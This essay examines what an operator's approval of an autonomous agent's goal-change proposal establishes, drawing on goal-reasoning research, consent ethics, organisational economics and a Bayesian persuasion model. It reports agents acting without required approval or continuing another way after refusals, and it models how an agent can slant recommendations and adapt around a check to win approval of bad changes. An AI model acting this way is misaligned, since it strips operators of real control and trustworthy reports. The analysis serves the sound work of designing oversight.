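# What an operator's approval establishes when the agent frames the proposal to change its goals

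## How an agent comes to propose a new goal, and where the operator enters

An autonomous agent is a computer system that pursues goals without continuous human control. In the simplest case, a person supplies the goal and the agent works out how to reach it. Some agents can also drop a goal, postpone it, or take up one that nobody gave them. Researchers call this goal reasoning. In *Goal Reasoning*, an overview of work at the US Naval Research Laboratory, Aha (2018) describes it as an agent's continual deliberation over its own goals, which may lead it to change them.

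A designer can require such an agent to get permission from the operator, the human with authority to accept or refuse its proposals, before it changes its goals. The agent sends a goal-change proposal, a message that asks to adopt, drop, replace or reorder a goal, and at an approval gate it may not proceed until the operator says yes. If the operator refuses, the current goal stays in force. The agent usually writes the message too, so it chooses which options, consequences and uncertainties the operator sees, and their wording and order. These choices are the framing of the proposal. What the operator's approval establishes depends partly on that framing and partly on what the agent discarded before writing the proposal.

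### From a surprise to a new goal

In classical planning, a program receives a starting state, a goal *g* and a model of the available actions, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads to *g*. It cannot change *g*. A goal-reasoning agent has a function β(*s*, *g*) → *g′*, which takes the current state *s* and goal *g* and returns a goal *g′* that may be new. Aha borrows this notation from the computer scientist Michael Cox.

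Aha thinks this ability is useful where nobody can specify the right goal for every situation in advance, and where the operator is not always available. The second condition is a problem for an approval gate, because an operator who is out of reach cannot approve anything. But if the operator were always present and well informed, they could simply choose the goals themselves. Gates therefore make most sense where the operator can answer a message but cannot see most of what the agent sees.

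Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010), in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, introduced a simple procedure for goal reasoning that several groups have since built on. In goal-driven autonomy, the planner produces a plan together with a list of expectations, which state what the agent should observe after each action. The agent then works through four steps:

1. It compares its observations with its expectations and notes any discrepancy.
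2. It looks for an explanation of the discrepancy.
3. It nominates one or more goals that suit the explanation.
4. It selects among the new and pending goals and passes its choice to the planner.

Aha's group put an agent of this kind on an Iver2, a 19-kilogram underwater vehicle with a top speed of about two metres per second. Its mission was a survey like those navies use to look for mines. The vehicle had to reach a start location, sweep a region in parallel lines and return to its launch point. During the mission, an unexpected surface vessel crossed the area. The vessel gave off engine noise in every version of the scenario, and in the hostile version it also sent out active sonar pings, which are pulses of sound used to find objects under water.

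The agent expected neither noise nor pings, so both counted as discrepancies. Many other differences did not count, because the detector applies a tolerance to numerical quantities and the planner predicts ranges of acceptable values. A detector that reported every small change in a sensor reading would be useless. But a deviation inside the range has no effect on any later step.

The explanation step discards more information. The vehicle used a version of an algorithm called DiscoverHistory, which constructs a history of events that would account for what the agent has observed. *DISCOVERHISTORY* (Molineaux, Kuter and Klenk, 2012) gives the example of a Mars rover that sets off for a new location and then observes that it is still at the old one. The algorithm can resolve the contradiction by adding an event that nobody observed, removing an event it had assumed, or changing an assumption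 about the initial conditions. A hidden pit under the rover would explain the observation, but so might other histories. The algorithm returns a set of plausible histories, and the agent takes the first and plans as if it were true. Molineaux and colleagues accept that the agent will sometimes choose wrongly, though later observations can make it revise the choice.

The vehicle's builders reimplemented a later version, in which the agent does not collect a set of explanations. *Continuous Explanation Generation in a Multi-Agent Domain* (Molineaux and Aha, 2015) describes how the agent searches through candidate explanations in order of cost and returns the first plausible one, with no guarantee that it is the best. In the paper's worked example, a robot learns that a member of an army patrol has unexpectedly left the starting point. An early stage of the search holds three candidates, with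 costs of 20, 21 and 8, and the search ends with a single explanation, that the person walked off along a known route. Each assumed action or initial fact adds 10 to the cost and each inferred event adds 6. Other terms depend on factors such as how long ago the supposed change happened and how deep the search has gone. Some of the terms track plausibility and others keep the search fast, so the total is not a probability. The agent therefore has no figure for how much likelier its explanation is than the next best one, and it may never have generated a second explanation.

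In the third step, a small set of rules produced the vehicle's goals. When the agent detected only engine noise, it concluded that a vessel was in range but formed no new goal. When it detected pings, it concluded that the vessel was hostile, and a rule then recommended a high-priority retreat to a designated safe point. The agent could not form a goal unless someone had written a rule for it. Wilson and Aha (2021), in *A Goal Reasoning Model for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, later listed what a vehicle ought to consider when another vessel intrudes: whether the two might collide, whether it needs a better estimate of the vessel's position and velocity, whether it should try to identify the vessel's type, and how much risk it would run by manoeuvring to find out. Several of these considerations could lead to goals other than retreat. Aha's own list of future extensions includes goals for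 gathering information about objects the vehicle meets and for reporting events of interest to human operators.

Finally, the agent ranked its goals by priority and planned only for the top one, so it never worked out what pursuing the others would have required or achieved. Wilson and Aha concede that the earlier model did not compute accurate cost estimates when choosing goals and ignored how a short-term choice would affect the rest of the mission. The gap extends beyond this vehicle. *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (2026) finds no explicit comparison of alternative goals in the work on goal-driven autonomy that it reviews.

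More elaborate designs compare more options before discarding the rest. The Goal Lifecycle, which *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) still uses, adds further stages for each goal, including generating several plans and committing to one of them. Aha describes a simulated disaster-relief mission in which such a system formulated three survey goals, selected the goal of surveying an airport, generated four plans for it using one or two vehicles, and committed to one plan. He would like future agents to compare the utilities of different goals and to keep the goals they do not immediately select.

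This narrowing can happen without any intent to mislead, or even the sensitivity to an operator's trust that researchers have built into some other robots. An agent could report all the information it has at the end of the fourth step and still leave out rival explanations, because it has none.

### How well the vehicle did

The group first ran 25 simulated trials, in which the vessel's behaviour varied at random between hostile and neutral and its route also varied. The vehicle responded appropriately in all of them. The group then ran six trials in the Chesapeake Bay, three hostile and three neutral, with a real vehicle and a calm sea but a surface vessel that was still simulated. The vehicle again formulated the correct goal every time. In the hostile trials it withdrew to its safe point and circled there until the vessel had gone.

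These results are good evidence that the agent can carry out its designers' rule on a small onboard computer. Because the designers stipulated that pings mean hostility, and no trial included a harmless vessel that pinged, the results provide no evidence for that link. Wilson, McMahon and colleagues (2018), in the full report of the tests, write of a "potentially hostile surface vessel", but the agent's explanation had no way to express "potentially".

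### Four places for a human

The vehicle retreated without asking anyone. According to Aha, most goal-reasoning agents obey the operator's commands and consider other goals only in a fully autonomous mode, for instance when the operator is out of contact. Other designs bring a person into the cycle at different points.

In the simplest arrangement, the operator enters at the end, when the agent has already selected a goal and asks for approval to pursue it. (Human-factors researchers grade arrangements like this by their level of automation.) The operator sees the options the agent discarded in the four steps only if the agent has kept them and chooses to include them.

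In another design, the agent asks a person before it has settled on a goal. *Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge* (Powell, Molineaux and Aha, 2011) describes T-ARTUE, an agent that learns from an expert which goal suits which situation. The less the current situation resembles a case in its memory, the more likely it is to ask. It sends the expert a full description of the state as it knows it and a list of the types of goal its planner can handle. The expert must reply with one goal, such as getting the ship to shelter when a storm is coming. T-ARTUE can also present rules it has generalised from earlier answers, and the expert either confirms some of them or rejects them all and supplies a goal instead. After a run, the expert can review and criticise the agent's choices.

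With criticism of every error, T-ARTUE maintained 90 percent of the performance of a hand-programmed agent after five training trials in one scenario and fifteen in another. Without any criticism, it could fail catastrophically because its queries gave the expert no way to correct a wrong assumption it had made early on. Approval gates may carry the same risk, because the operator also answers only what the agent raises. But Powell and colleagues used automated oracles in place of human experts, so their tests don't show how well a person would read such a query.

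*Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules* (Brameld, Castro and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that assigns goals to fire engines, ambulances and police in a simulated city after an earthquake. A trainer watches the system formulate and select goals. When the trainer disagrees, they pause the simulation, assign a different goal and mark the features of the case that justify it. The system then adds an exception to its rules. For example, the rule "do nothing" becomes "do nothing, except that if a person is buried, dig them out". The trainer can also rewind the simulation, since people often notice a mistake late.

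This gives the human a say at the third and fourth steps, well before the proposal is finished. But the trainer's map shows only what the agents' sensors have picked up, so the trainer shares the agents' blind spots. The system created 1,305 goals in its simulation of Kobe, and each one stood unless the trainer objected. Silence may have meant that the trainer agreed or that the trainer was looking at another part of the map.

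In the remaining design, the agent disagrees with the goal it has been given. Aha and Coman (2017) define rebel agents as agents that can object to, or even reject, goals that others assign them. An agent might do so because it has information that the operator lacks, and it might recommend another goal and explain why. Dannenhauer, Floyd and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Rebel Behavior in Goal Reasoning Agents*, imagine a delivery drone that comes upon a car crash, abandons its delivery and flies the driver to hospital, leaving too little fuel to deliver the package. Asked why, the drone replies that it is programmed to prevent loss of life and that the injuries looked serious. An agent would produce such an answer by tracing its new goal back to the explanation behind it, then to the anomaly that explanation accounts for, and then to the plan it was following at the time.

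Dannenhauer and colleagues offer the drone as a motivating example and do not report a working system. Their proposal would still give an operator much more than a bare request, because the operator could question the agent's reasons. However, the trace would record only the steps the agent took. If the agent stopped searching before it reached a rival explanation, the operator could ask about that explanation, but the trace would have no record of it.

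### Two messages about the same pings

Now add an approval gate to the underwater vehicle. The gate is purely illustrative, and so are the messages and figures that follow. Suppose that the vehicle is at the surface with a radio link to its operator, and that it has surveyed 60 percent of its region when it picks up the pings. It has selected the goal of retreating and must wait for a yes. If the operator refuses, it carries on with the survey. It could send this:

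> Hostile vessel detected. Retreat?

Or it could send this:

> A surface vessel is producing engine noise and active sonar pings. It is most likely a hostile vessel searching for this vehicle (about 70 percent confidence), but it could be a civilian vessel using sonar for its own work. Retreating now would leave 40 percent of the region unsurveyed until the vessel departs. Should this vehicle retreat or continue the survey?

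The short message presents hostility as an observation, when the agent inferred it in the explanation step from the pings the sonar detected. The message also offers only one course of action, so the operator sees the survey only as what happens if they refuse.

The vehicle that Aha describes could have sent the short message with no change to its reasoning. To send the longer one, it would have had to keep a rival explanation, assign a probability to each explanation, and estimate how much a retreat would harm the mission. A designer who wants the longer message therefore has to change the agent as well as the operator's screen. But the longer message takes more time to read while a possibly hostile vessel closes in, and the 70 percent is still the agent's own estimate, which the operator may be unable to check.

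Suppose the operator says yes, and the vessel turns out to be a trawler looking for fish. If the operator had read only the short message, was he or she judging the vessel to be hostile, or only agreeing that a vehicle should retreat from hostile vessels? If the operator had read the longer one, would the yes show that he or she had considered that the vessel might be a trawler and still thought the retreat worth the lost survey?

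## Write down what the approval is meant to establish

Whichever message the operator read, saying yes let the vehicle go. That approval does not prove that the vessel was hostile, that retreating was wise, or that the operator should answer for the gap in the survey. Each of those claims needs its own support. Anyone who designs an approval gate or relies on a log of past approvals should therefore write down which claims an approval is supposed to support.

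### Six claims behind one yes

People commonly take an approval to show one or more of the following about the operator. The last column applies each claim to the vehicle's short message ("Hostile vessel detected. Retreat?") and to its longer one, which gave the odds and the cost.

| The operator... | What must be true | The vehicle's retreat |
|---|---|---|
| authorised the change | The operator had the right to change this goal, knew that a yes would release the agent to act, and intended that | Either message can support this |
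| understood it | The operator had a broadly correct idea of the new goal, the reason for it and what would follow | The short message omits the 40 percent of the region left unsurveyed, and gives hostility as a fact |
| judged it better than the current goal | The operator compared the likely results of the two goals | Only the longer message gives enough for a comparison |
| judged it the best available | The operator also compared it with the other goals the agent could pursue | Neither message mentions, for example, moving off a little to identify the vessel |
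| accepted its risks | The operator knew the main ways it could go wrong, and had standing to accept them for whoever would bear them | A gap in a mine survey may endanger crews who never see either message |
| took responsibility for it | The operator knew that they would answer for the result, and had the information, time and power to refuse | The operator may have no way to check the 70 percent before the vessel arrives |

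An operator can authorise a change without any view of its merits, like a supervisor who signs whatever a trusted colleague sends. An operator can also prefer the retreat to the survey while suspecting that something else would be better than both. In the third and fourth rows, the operator may have made the comparison and got it wrong. People who rely on an approval usually care less about what the operator thought than about whether the new goal is better.

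### Would the operator have refused?

An approval establishes a claim to the degree that the operator would have refused if the claim were false. Testing this requires working out what message the agent would have sent in that case, and how the operator would have responded to it.

If the vessel were really a trawler whose sonar sounds the same, the vehicle's rule would still infer hostility from the pings. The vehicle would send the same short message, and the operator would approve again. The approval therefore doesn't establish that the vessel is hostile. Approval of the longer message wouldn't establish it either, because the trawler's pings would have produced the same 70 percent.

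A yes to the longer message can establish that the operator thought the retreat worth its drawbacks at those odds. If the vehicle had estimated the chance of hostility at 20 percent, or had surveyed almost nothing so far, the operator would have seen different figures and might have refused. An operator with only the short message would have said yes regardless. But the agent supplied the figures, and if they are wrong, the operator's judgement, though reasonable, doesn't apply to the actual situation.

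The test also applies to the claim that the operator understood the proposal. Would they have refused it if they had not understood it? In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about the permission requests they get from AI agents. Among the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7 percent reported reading requests carefully and 20.6 percent reported approving by default. Someone who approves by default would have said yes either way, so their approval does not show that they understood. These figures are self-reported, and the true share of careful readers may well be lower.

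### Authorising a change and following the procedure

Doctors also need approval from people who usually know less than they do, and medical ethics has a developed account of what that approval establishes. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp argue in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* (1986) that "informed consent" has two quite different meanings.

In one sense, informed consent is an autonomous authorisation. The patient substantially understands the treatment, is substantially free of control by others, and intentionally authorises the doctor to proceed. Someone who authorises an act uses their own authority to give another person the right to do it, and takes on at least part of the responsibility. A patient who merely submits to a doctor's orders hasn't done this. Faden and Beauchamp compare such a patient to a child who submits to a spanking from the school principal without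 giving permission for it.

In the other sense, informed consent is whatever satisfies the institution's rules. Under a North Carolina statute they discuss, a signed form counted as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood the disclosure, even if the actual patient did not. They also imagine the reverse case, in which a nineteen-year-old thinks hard and agrees to give her twin sister a kidney in a state where nobody under twenty-one can consent to surgery. She has authorised the operation, but her consent has no legal effect.

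An approval gate's log is evidence of consent in the procedural sense. It shows that someone with the right login pressed the button. Faden and Beauchamp would consider one set of rules for the gate better than another, other things being equal, if it produced more real authorisations, rejected fewer of them, and let through fewer approvals that only look like them. Requiring the operator to type a reason might stop some reflexive approvals, but it would also delay an operator who already understands the situation while the vessel gets closer.

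On their account, an operator can fully authorise a goal that the agent invented, because who thought of the proposal makes no difference. The agent also doesn't have to disclose anything the operator already knows. An operator who is tracking the vessel on radar and knows the state of the survey could give a well-informed yes to the short message. The agent's framing undermines authorisation when it leaves the operator with false beliefs, or steers the choice so strongly that the agent is in effect controlling it.

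Even a well-informed approval covers a limited range of actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes consent as agreement to an act "under a certain description". By that standard, an operator who approved a retreat from a hostile vessel did not clearly approve a retreat from a trawler.

The medical analogy is limited, and Faden and Beauchamp themselves confine their concept to medicine and research. A competent patient is deciding about their own body, so their informed refusal settles the matter even if everyone else thinks it foolish. The vehicle's operator acts for an organisation and can be wrong about what it needs, so a retreat they genuinely authorised can still be a mistake.

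Some philosophers think that autonomous authorisation is the wrong standard even in medicine. *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent*, a 2011 article, challenges it for clinical research. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related objection, about a patient who gets a simple explanation and fails to understand it only through their own neglect. If the doctor gave the patient a fair chance to choose well, the doctor may not be to blame for a poor choice. Similarly, an operator who ignored a clear message at an approval gate may fairly have to answer for the result. But this doesn't show that the operator compared the two goals, because they couldn't have used a message they hadn't read to make the comparison.

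The encyclopedia also points out that a patient's no often counts even when the patient lacks the information to give a valid yes. A gate should treat an operator's answer the same way. An ill-informed refusal should still stop the change, because the current goal is the only one anyone has authorised.

### Who is really deciding

An operator can keep the right to refuse and still decide very little. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Their economic model has a boss and a subordinate, who can carry out one of several projects or none. At first the projects all look alike, and some are so bad that neither party would choose a project blindly.

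The boss's effort gives a probability *E* of learning what every project would yield, and the subordinate's effort gives a probability *e*. The boss's favourite project is worth *B* to the boss. The subordinate's favourite is worth *b* to the subordinate but only α*B* to the boss on average, where α is at most 1 and measures how well the project serves the boss. Likewise, the boss's favourite is worth β*b* to the subordinate on average.

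A boss who has learned the payoffs picks their own favourite. A boss who has not must rely on the subordinate, who proposes *their* favourite if they have learned the payoffs. Refusing would yield nothing and approving yields α*B* on average, so the boss approves. Before subtracting the cost of the boss's effort, the boss can expect

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

Suppose *E* is 0.2, *e* is 0.5 and α is 0.6. The boss then chooses the project 20 percent of the time and the subordinate effectively chooses it 40 percent of the time. In the remaining 40 percent, neither knows enough and nothing happens. The boss's expected payoff is 0.44*B*. Whenever the subordinate effectively chooses, the boss says yes. Saying yes is sensible each time, but it doesn't show that the project is the best one available, because the boss would have approved a worse one just as readily.

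If the boss is going to approve anyway, why not give the decision away? Aghion and Tirole show that this can be rational. Under the boss's authority, the subordinate's knowledge is useful to the subordinate only when the boss is uninformed, so becoming informed gains them (1 − *E*)*b*. If the subordinate holds the right to decide, the gain is (1 − β*E*)*b*, which is larger whenever β is below 1. The subordinate therefore shows more initiative. The boss's payoff, again before costs, becomes

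*e*α*B* + (1 − *e*)*EB*.

If delegation raised *e* from 0.5 to 0.7 and left *E* unchanged, the boss would get 0.48*B*, more than before. If *e* stayed at 0.5, the boss would get only 0.40*B*. The boss loses control over which project goes ahead by delegating, and a boss who is already very well informed should keep the decision.

This argument about initiative probably doesn't apply to the underwater vehicle. The vehicle doesn't become discouraged when an operator overrules it, and its designers can set how long it searches for explanations regardless of who makes the final decision. The argument about the boss's limited attention applies much better. In the model, overload and urgency both give the subordinate more real authority, even when the boss keeps the formal right to decide. An operator who is watching twenty vehicles while a possibly hostile vessel approaches one of them is both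 overloaded and short of time.

As a middle course, the subordinate can act without prior approval while the boss keeps the power to stop the project later, at some loss. The boss will then intervene only when the stakes are high enough to justify that loss. This could suit the vehicle, because an operator can send it back to finish the survey but cannot recover it once someone else has taken it.

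In the model, requiring approval can also reduce what the approver learns when interests diverge enough. Suppose the subordinate has information that would make it easier for the boss to investigate. The subordinate gets β*b* on average when the boss is informed and *eb* when the boss is uninformed, so if β is smaller than *e*, the subordinate does better by staying quiet. A subordinate who holds the right to decide doesn't have this reason to withhold information.

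Aghion and Tirole describe a countermeasure in a footnote. If one of the projects would harm the boss, and the boss can verify the subordinate's evidence, the boss can refuse every proposal that comes without evidence ruling out the harmful project. Approval under that policy establishes that the project is not the harmful one, even though the boss never learns which project is best. The vehicle's operator could likewise refuse any retreat proposed without a recording of the pings, which would guard against a faulty detection but not against a trawler.

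### Responsibility without control

If the retreat turns out badly, the operator may be blamed because their name is in the log. Elish (2019) explains in *Moral Crumple Zones* why that can be unfair. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

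One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the remaining auxiliary pumps, and over a third of the core melted. The *Los Angeles Times* primarily blamed "human error".

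Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse. She objects that they were blamed while the people who had designed a misleading control room and the managers who had tolerated weeks of trouble from a clogged pipe were not. Those operators overrode an automatic system, whereas the vehicle's operator goes along with one, but both act on information that someone else decided how to present. Faden and Beauchamp allow that a person who authorises an act may bear the whole responsibility for it, provided that whoever carries it out is not negligent. When an agent sends a misleading proposal, it seems right to shift much of the responsibility to the people who built the agent and the gate.

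Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, remain aware of the temptation to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

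Meeting these requirements would give a system's overseers a fair chance to understand and refuse, but it would not show that they had understood any particular decision or compared it with the alternatives. The article also does not generally require a human to approve each decision before the system acts. Its strictest rule, for remote biometric identification, is that nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although there are exceptions in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

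These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products that fall under EU safety legislation. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14, so designers can already use the article as a checklist.

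### How far a yes reaches

The vehicle's operator might approve one retreat, every retreat during the current mission, or a standing rule to retreat from pings. A broad approval is not inherently defective. Faden and Beauchamp note that a patient could autonomously authorise a doctor to make all their treatment decisions. But an operator who approves a standing rule in harbour has judged only the rule. They never see the proposal to flee from the trawler, so they cannot refuse it.

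In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 research proposals for letting users set an AI agent's permissions, then tried out five commercial agents. Some proposals offer a fixed choice such as "always", "once" or "never". Others accept rules in ordinary language, and five predict the permissions from context without asking the user. Twelve enforce permissions deterministically, through fixed checks or the user's own decisions, rather than relying on an AI model's judgement. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, two of them only between sessions.

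Four of the five commercial agents asked the user for approval at least some of the time, but the Claude chatbot sometimes created an email draft without asking, even when the user had set that action to "Needs approval". The browser log marked the request as not requiring approval, and Claude said it had inferred permission from the prompt. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic, which makes Claude. In such a case, even the first row of the table doesn't hold, because the user had reserved the decision and the agent never asked them. A log should therefore record who or what gave each approval.

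They found a different problem in Claude Cowork, a desktop agent. A new session starts without earlier sessions' permissions, but if the user reopens an old session, its permissions are still active. The researchers found no way to revoke them within the app. These products change quickly and may behave differently now. Still, a user who believes they approved something for one afternoon may have approved it for as long as that session exists.

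Most of this work concerns permission for actions, such as reading a folder or sending an email. An agent can stay within all of its permissions and still pursue something the user never asked for. Salerno and colleagues interviewed one practitioner who gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and the agent changed others as well. Another practitioner refused several of the agent's requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued another way.

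Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. An approval gate for goals needs the same distinction. If the operator refuses the retreat, the vehicle may still propose to hide on the seabed until the vessel has gone if the operator objected only to the safe point, but not if the operator objected to interrupting the survey at all. Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may click "allow" out of fatigue.

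OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, also covers limits on what a model does by itself. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) lists several ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors, including controlling side effects, staying within bounds and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that a model working as an agent should fill in details autonomously while carefully controlling its effects on the real world. The designer of a gate must still decide where a detail ends and a new goal begins. For the vehicle, the route to the safe point is presumably a detail, but going home and abandoning the survey is a new goal.

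### When a yes should lapse

The same EU amendment contains a useful model for deciding when an approval stops counting. Article 75b, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets a company under investigation offer commitments to comply with the law. The EU's AI Office can make those commitments binding and close the case. It may reopen the case if the facts behind the decision change materially, if the company breaks its commitments, or if it supplied incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

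All three grounds suit the vehicle's case. The operator's approval could lapse if the pings stop or the vessel turns away, if the vehicle heads anywhere other than the safe point, or if the vehicle left relevant information it had out of its message. The third ground matters most when the agent writes its own proposals, and it is the hardest to apply because someone has to find out what the agent knew.

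The vehicle relies on its own detector to tell whether the facts have changed, and the detector does not flag deviations within its tolerance. The designer should therefore name the facts that would void the approval and add a time limit that does not depend on the detector. The vehicle also needs a fallback in case the approval lapses while it is underwater and out of contact, because returning automatically to the survey could take it back to a hostile vessel.

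For this gate, the designer might write:

> A yes authorises one retreat to the safe point. It records the operator's judgement that retreating is better than continuing the survey, given the odds and the loss stated in the message. It does not show that the vessel is hostile or that no better option exists. The approval lapses after 30 minutes, or earlier if the pings stop. The vehicle then holds its position, surfaces when it is safe, and asks again.

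Before the mission starts, the operator should read the written statement of what an approval is meant to establish. Otherwise, people who later rely on the approval may hold the operator to a claim he or she never meant to make.

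## Work out how much evidence one approval gives

An approval supports a claim more or less strongly, and a short calculation shows how strongly. Take the claim that the new goal is better than the current one. Call a goal change good if that is true of it and bad if it is not. Then

posterior odds = prior odds × P(approve | good) / P(approve | bad).

The prior odds are the number of good changes for every bad one before anyone has asked the operator. If 30 percent of the possible changes are good, the prior odds are 3 to 7. P(approve | good) is the share of good changes that end in approval, and P(approve | bad) is the share of bad changes that do. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how much evidence an approval gives. The posterior odds are the odds that a change is good once the operator has approved it.

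Suppose the operator approves 90 percent of good changes and 60 percent of bad ones. The ratio of these rates is 1.5, the posterior odds are 9 to 14, and an approved change has a 39 percent chance of being good. If the operator approved only 10 percent of the bad changes, the ratio would be 9 and the chance would be 79 percent. Refusing more often does not make approval stronger evidence unless the extra refusals fall mainly on bad changes. An operator who approves 45 percent of good changes and 5 percent of bad ones also has a ratio of 9, but refuses more than half of the good changes.

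P(approve | bad) is usually the hardest number to find because approval logs don't record which proposals were bad. To estimate it, an organisation has to test its operators on proposals it already knows to be bad.

A second approver can add evidence only by catching things the first one missed. If each operator's approval has a ratio of 3 and their mistakes are independent, the two approvals together have a ratio of 9. If both operators read the same misleading message and make the same mistake, the second approval adds no evidence.

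### An agent that never breaks its rule

The agent also affects the ratio, because it decides which changes to recommend. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked how far one party can sway a perfectly rational listener just by choosing what information to produce. In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the truth, and a judge wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, such as which forensic tests to order, and must report the result honestly.

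The agent here takes the prosecutor's place, and the operator takes the judge's. The agent wants every change approved. The operator approves a change if it has at least a 50 percent chance of being good. Only 30 percent are good, so an operator who learned nothing would refuse them all. If the agent recommended exactly the good ones, it would get approval 30 percent of the time.

The agent can double that. Out of every 100 possible changes, it could recommend all 30 good ones and 30 of the 70 bad ones. It tells the operator this rule and always follows it, so the operator works out that a recommended change has a 50 percent chance of being good, and approves it. The agent now gets approval 60 percent of the time, and half of the changes the operator approves are bad.

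The agent has no better rule. If it recommended any more bad changes, the chance would fall below 50 percent and the operator would refuse everything. If it recommended fewer, it would give up approvals it could have had. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that a listener who is exactly indifferent does what the sender wants. Without that assumption, the agent could recommend very slightly fewer bad changes.)

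Out of 100 proposed changes, an operator who follows the recommendations correctly approves 30 good ones, wrongly approves 30 bad ones and correctly refuses the other 40, and so is right 70 times. Refusing everything would have been right just as often. The operator has made no mistake in reasoning, but following the recommendations is no more accurate than refusing every change.

The likelihood ratio here is 1 divided by 3/7, or about 2.3. It comes entirely from the agent's choice of what to recommend, because the operator approves every recommendation, good or bad. Someone who already knows that the agent recommended a change learns nothing more about its merits from the operator's approval.

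With a prior probability *p* that a change is good and an approval threshold *t*, where *p* is below *t*, the agent recommends every good change and a share *p*(1 − *t*)/[*t*(1 − *p*)] of the bad ones. It wins approval with probability *p*/*t*, and an approved change is good with probability *t*. If the agent's ideas improve but *p* stays below *t*, the operator approves more changes, but each approved change is no more likely to be good. If 40 percent of changes were good and the threshold were 50 percent, the agent could recommend two thirds of the bad changes and win approval 80 percent of the time, and half the approved changes would still be bad.

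Raising the threshold helps. At 75 percent, the agent can recommend only one in seven of the bad changes, and three quarters of the approved changes are good. But the operator then has to refuse a proposal that is 60 percent likely to be good, even if approving it would leave them better off. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that a listener who can also commit in advance can force full disclosure by refusing whenever any doubt remains. An organisation could write such a rule into its approval gate, though it would lose good changes whenever the agent couldn't remove the doubt.

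### Adding an independent check

Suppose the organisation adds a check that the agent does not control. The check flags a share *c* of the bad changes the agent recommends and none of the good ones. The agent cannot predict which bad changes the check will flag, and the operator refuses every flagged change.

At first the check works well. If *c* is 0.5 and the agent keeps to its old rule, the check removes 15 of the 30 bad recommendations. The operator approves 30 good changes and 15 bad ones, so two thirds of the approved changes are good. But the operator would keep approving even with up to 30 unflagged bad changes, so an agent that adapts can recommend more bad changes until 30 get past the check.

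Let *x* be the share of bad changes that the agent recommends. Out of 100 possible changes, 70*x*(1 − *c*) are bad, recommended and unflagged. The operator keeps approving as long as these do not outnumber the 30 good ones:

70*x*(1 − *c*) ≤ 30, so *x* ≤ (3/7)/(1 − *c*).

When *c* is 0.5, the agent can recommend 60 of the 70 bad changes. The check catches 30 of them and the other 30 get through, as many as before. When *c* reaches 4/7, or about 57 percent, *x* reaches 1 and the agent has no more bad changes to add. Above that point it recommends everything, and the chance that an approved change is good is 30/[30 + 70(1 − *c*)].

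| Share of bad changes the check catches | Share of bad changes the agent recommends | Share of all changes approved | Approved changes that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 60% | 50% |
| 25% | 57% | 60% | 50% |
| 50% | 86% | 60% | 50% |
| 57% (4/7) | 100% | 60% | 50% |
| 75% | 100% | 47.5% | 63% |
| 90% | 100% | 37% | 81% |

A company could therefore buy a check that catches half of all bad proposals, see good results in the first month, and lose the benefit once the agent had adapted. It should measure how many bad proposals the check catches again whenever it updates or retrains the agent.

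The threshold comes from *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025), which proves it for any prior and any approval threshold. The paper's detector flags false statements, which is slightly different from flagging bad changes. When the detection rate is above 4/7, the sender sometimes describes a good change as bad, because the detector can then prove the change is good by flagging the statement as false. At a detection rate of 90 percent, the paper's formulas imply that about 77 percent of approved changes are good, a little below the table's 81 percent.

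Vagueness is a worse problem for a detector of false statements. Min and Ederer show that if the sender is allowed to be vague, for example by saying that the state is "either zero or one", the detector becomes useless however accurate it is, because a vague message is never false. An agent could similarly write that a retreat "may be advisable", so a check at an approval gate should examine the proposed change itself as well as the sentences about it.

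The check should also be able to confirm that a change is good. Suppose the organisation fully investigates a random half of all changes, instead of catching half the bad ones, and tells the operator the result. Among the 50 it investigates, the operator approves the 15 good ones. Among the other 50, the agent can do no better than before, so the operator approves 15 good ones and 15 bad ones. Two thirds of the approved changes are now good, and the agent cannot undo the improvement. With the one-sided check, every unflagged proposal looked better, so the agent could add bad ones. After a random audit, the operator knows which proposals nobody has investigated and has no reason to think better of them.

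### What the result depends on

The calculation assumes that the operator knows the agent's reporting rule. Suppose the operator believes that the agent recommends one of every seven bad changes, when it actually recommends three. The operator would then think that 75 percent of the approved changes were good, when only 50 percent were, even if the agent followed its rule every time.

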